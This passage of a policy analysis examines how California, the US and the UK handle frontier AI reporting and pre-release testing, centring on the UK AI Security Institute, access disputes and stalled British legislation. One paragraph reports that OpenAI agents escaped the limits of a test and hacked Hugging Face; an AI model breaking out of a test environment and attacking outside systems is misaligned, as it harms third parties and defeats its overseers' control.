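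California relies much more on publication. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of those frameworks. Companies are therefore legally bound to do what they promised, which answers part of the objection to voluntary reporting, but this also gives them a reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues found frameworks full of phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which would be hard to enforce, and they note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

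SB 53 covers one subject that the 2023 proposal missed, the catastrophic risks from developers using models internally. Large developers must regularly send summaries of their assessments of these risks to California's emergency services office. Singer and colleagues describe the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. They think California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure that the government learns enough about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have similar frameworks.

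### Voluntary access in the United States

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order for a new voluntary framework. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, officials had until 1 August to design it. Developers can ask whether a model they are working on is a "covered frontier model", which the director of the National Security Agency decides. They can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Pillsbury, another law firm, lists protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, and safeguards against hackers and insiders. These measures address the leaks that worried Mulani and Whittlestone.

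The American framework otherwise resembles the early access that the two authors thought inadequate on its own. They wanted at least a month's notice before release, but the framework provides for at most 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier plan. The government's tests under the order concern hacking, so they would not show whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

The order rules out mandatory licensing, but Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* suggests that participation may be close to compulsory in practice. A company that refuses risks its reputation and could attract scrutiny on national security grounds. Events soon made this more plausible. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI initially limited the release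 of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. Companies are under pressure to cooperate, but without a good statute that would specify what officials can demand and protect companies from liability for what they disclose.

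## What the UK built instead: testing models before release

The UK government built the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which tests AI models itself, usually shortly before or after release and always with the developer's consent. It did this instead of adopting the voluntary pilot or a reporting law like those in the EU and California. The institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

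### The official papers of autumn 2023

On 27 October 2023, four months after the post and days before Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a list of nine practices for developers to consider. One of them, "model reporting and information sharing", was the closest official counterpart to the training run report. It would help governments see how companies develop and use advanced AI. Companies would share information about their internal processes, safety incidents and particular models, and would give different details to governments, other developers, independent experts and the public.

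Before training a model, a company would assess the model's risks and set risk thresholds at which it would add protections or pause. It would define these thresholds by test results as far as possible. When a model reached a threshold, the company would tell the relevant government authority and explain what protections it planned. It would report again before deployment, after adding those protections and reassessing the remaining risk.

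Thresholds and timetables would alert officials at different times. In the earlier invented example, a scheduled report tells them halfway through training that the model completes 15% of the tasks in a hacking test. If the company reported only when the model reached a threshold it had set at 30%, officials would not learn of the 15% result. They would hear as soon as the model reached 30%, without waiting for the next scheduled report, but would have less time to prepare. Ministers suggested that companies consult governments about thresholds and set additional, lower ones, which would help.

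None of this was compulsory. Ministers called the paper a "potential menu" and did not say which British body should receive the information. The paper's resemblance to the 2023 post is weak evidence that the post influenced it, because ministers said leading companies had already committed to six practices, including information sharing, in July 2023, the month of the White House commitments.

In November 2023, the UK government set out its plans for AISI in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*. AISI would test advanced models, carry out safety research and help developers, governments and researchers exchange information. Its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from unexpected advances in AI, an aim very similar to closing the foresight gap. AISI grew out of the Taskforce that Mulani and Whittlestone had suggested as an alternative host for their scheme.

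Ministers acknowledged a "lack of clear channels" for developers to share information with government. They suggested that AISI could act as a trusted intermediary and help set up a process for companies to tell public safety bodies about their systems. The exchange would be voluntary, and ministers did not say what companies should disclose or whether they should do so before or during training.

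Ministers planned the testing in much more detail. Most tests of leading models took place inside the companies, and nobody outside could verify the results. Some tests also required secret national security knowledge that only governments have. These are good reasons for a government to run its own tests, but not to do without developers' reports. AISI would not be a regulator or take responsibility for decisions to release a model.

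| Feature | 2023 proposal | October 2023 paper | AISI in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Office for Artificial Intelligence, or the Taskforce | Any "relevant government authority" | A dedicated institute that grew out of the Taskforce |
| Size | Three people | Not applicable | More than 100 technical staff |
| What companies share | Test results and compute | Risk assessments, incidents, information about particular models | Mainly access to models |
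| When | Before and during training; before and after release | When a model reaches a risk threshold; again before deployment | Usually shortly before release, sometimes after |
| Legal footing | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |

AISI's size largely removes the doubt about whether a small team could judge what developers sent it. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit AISI with bringing top technical talent into government despite lower salaries, and with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release.

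### How companies gave access

AISI had to wait for the access that companies had promised in June 2023. In April 2024, Politico reported that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had not yet let AISI test a model before release, and that only Google DeepMind had come close to doing so. Jack Clark of Anthropic, Whittlestone's co-author in 2021, told Politico that such testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". It would have been easier for companies to report figures they had already collected than to set up access for outsiders in the busy weeks before a launch.

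Access improved later that year. AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its October release and OpenAI's o1 before its December release.

In 2025, the government signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI's memorandum, signed in July, came closest to the 2023 proposal because it included plans for a programme to share technical information about capabilities and security risks. But it was not legally binding and, unlike the training run report, had no list of contents or timetable. In December, Google DeepMind agreed to share models, data and ideas with AISI for joint research.

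A dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that when a developer shares information can depend on what counts as a release. Google made the model available to the public in March 2025 but called it experimental, and published a model card only weeks later. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit. Google said it had kept them, but told Time that it had given AISI the model only after the March launch. Under the 2023 timetable, officials would have expected a report a month before that launch. Google could have argued that an experimental version did not count, but postponing a report due before training would have been harder.

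By December 2025, when AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had tested more than thirty models. On average, models could complete half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. The length of the hacking tasks they could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. Officials can use such trends to estimate what the next model will be able to do without knowing how much compute it was trained with, so they can do some of the forecasting that Mulani and Whittlestone wanted developers' reports to support. But the estimate will be wrong if the next model departs from the trend, and notice of an unusually large training run would give officials a reason to expect that.

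### What AISI learns about training

It is not public whether AISI receives anything like a training run report. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that AISI's researchers get no information about how companies train leading models, which suggests that it does not. AISI may learn more privately, for instance through its agreement with OpenAI.

AISI knows something about how companies use AI internally. On 29 November 2026, its directors wrote to Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, about the growing risks (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). A German blog post on the letter, ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), repeats several of the developers' figures. OpenAI says its researchers direct an average of almost six eight-hour days of work by AI agents for each day they work themselves, up from half a day at the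 start of the year. Anthropic says AI leads 26% of its research and development, up from less than 1% in February. These figures show officials how fast companies are automating their research, but not which models are in training or how those models score on tests.

According to ai-monitor, AISI's directors also warned that companies use their most capable models internally for months before government testers get access, and may never release some of them. Reports on training runs would reach officials sooner.

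### The White House request of September 2026

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A British official confirmed the report the next day. A senior American official said the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, and called this US policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

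Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI. The company said that only certain American organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. Stan notes that Bloomberg describes AISI as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, but its money and staff were of little use without access to the model.

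The interruption does not seem to have ended AISI's early access for good. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Guardian report that British officials were worried in early December about losing that access.

Mulani and Whittlestone's scheme would probably have been less affected by this interruption, although nobody has tried the scheme. Officials would have received a report on Mythos 5.1 before its training and others during it. If Anthropic had taken as long over training and testing as the invented company, the first report would have arrived about seven months before launch. The White House could not have taken back the information officials already had. The White House's stated reason also applies less to reports than to models, because a thief could attack computer systems with a stolen model but not with a list of test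 scores.

This advantage might not have lasted. The scheme also relied on companies' consent, and the White House could have asked them to stop sending reports. Companies' compute plans and chip locations are sensitive, and American officials might not want a foreign government to learn about a new hacking ability before they had prepared for it themselves. Without access to the model, AISI would also have been unable to check the reports, though they would still have given it much of the advance warning.

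### The law that Labour promised

Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding regulation for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In November 2024 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the new Labour government, said it would legislate within a year to make companies' voluntary testing agreements binding. Ministers then postponed the bill. By September 2026 they had become much vaguer, and the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told a Commons committee in a letter only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". A few weeks later, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described the government as struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

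MPs had become more insistent after July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face. In September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask what companies had to report after such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). A reporting duty alone would not have given officials early warning of this attack because, according to ai-monitor, OpenAI noticed it only when Hugging Face reported the break-in.

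On 18 November, another group of MPs published the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). They found that Britain had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI, and listed ten gaps. Three bear directly on the 2023 proposal:

- **Model access.** AISI has no statutory power to obtain models, and voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that it will get them before release. The White House had demonstrated this two months earlier.
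- **Evidence before release.** Developers do not have to provide evidence that a model is safe before releasing it. This would be a heavier duty than sending a training run report, since a company can report a worrying test result without showing that it has dealt with the danger.
- **Incident reporting.** Developers have no general duty to report safety incidents. Mulani and Whittlestone did not ask for incident reports even on a voluntary basis.

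The committee also wanted stronger controls on training and on companies' internal use of models before release. It recommended combining specific rules with a broader legal duty on developers to prevent harm. However, it recognised that most of the leading models come from firms in the United States and China, which are outside Britain's jurisdiction.

Eleven days later, AISI's directors gave ministers further reason for concern. In a letter quoted by The Straits Times in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence" they will be adequate for much more capable systems. They also thought AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, but stressed that they were highly uncertain. Burnham read part of the letter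 to MPs the next day, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

Burnham responded by calling for an international agreement. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he said that developers should be open with governments and the public about what they know, report incidents quickly and let independent experts check how they manage risks. This is close to what Mulani and Whittlestone wanted, and like them, he asked companies to cooperate rather than announcing a law that would require it. He planned to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027, and AISI would publish draft international standards before then.

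In the same statement, the government promised to pass a cybersecurity bill requiring essential services, such as health, energy and water, to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Under that bill, a water company would have to report a serious attack by an AI agent, but ministers have so far not been willing to require the agent's developer to report what the agent had done.

### Whether a law would cost Britain access

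On 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent testing of models before release. He told the BBC that Britain might regulate and then find that it had "lost access to the frontier models", as Constantin reported, and said that no country could pass such a law alone. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) links his argument to the concentration of frontier development in the United States and China. Reynolds also said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

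Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. He is right about jurisdiction, because a country can regulate products sold to its people wherever a company makes them. But companies might still choose not to sell their best models in Britain, which was Reynolds's main fear. American developers still sell models in the EU, which already requires reports, though they have more to lose by leaving its much larger market. Britain also has more to regulate than Reynolds implied, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

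The events of September weaken his case further. AISI did not get access to Mythos 5.1 even though Britain had no such law, so avoiding legislation does not guarantee access. But the events also support his case somewhat, because they showed that the White House is willing to intervene between American companies and British testers. It might do so again if it disliked a British law.

Reynolds's argument against compulsory testing is weaker against compulsory reporting. A company can send a report without handing over its model or delaying its launch, and one that already keeps similar records for the EU could prepare a British version cheaply. The bigger risk of compulsory reporting is that AISI could lose the voluntary access it already has. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. Parliament could give the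 reports to a separate regulator so that AISI would not have to police the companies whose goodwill it needs. However, the officials in the Guardian's report feared that even a separate regulator could lead to AISI losing its early access.
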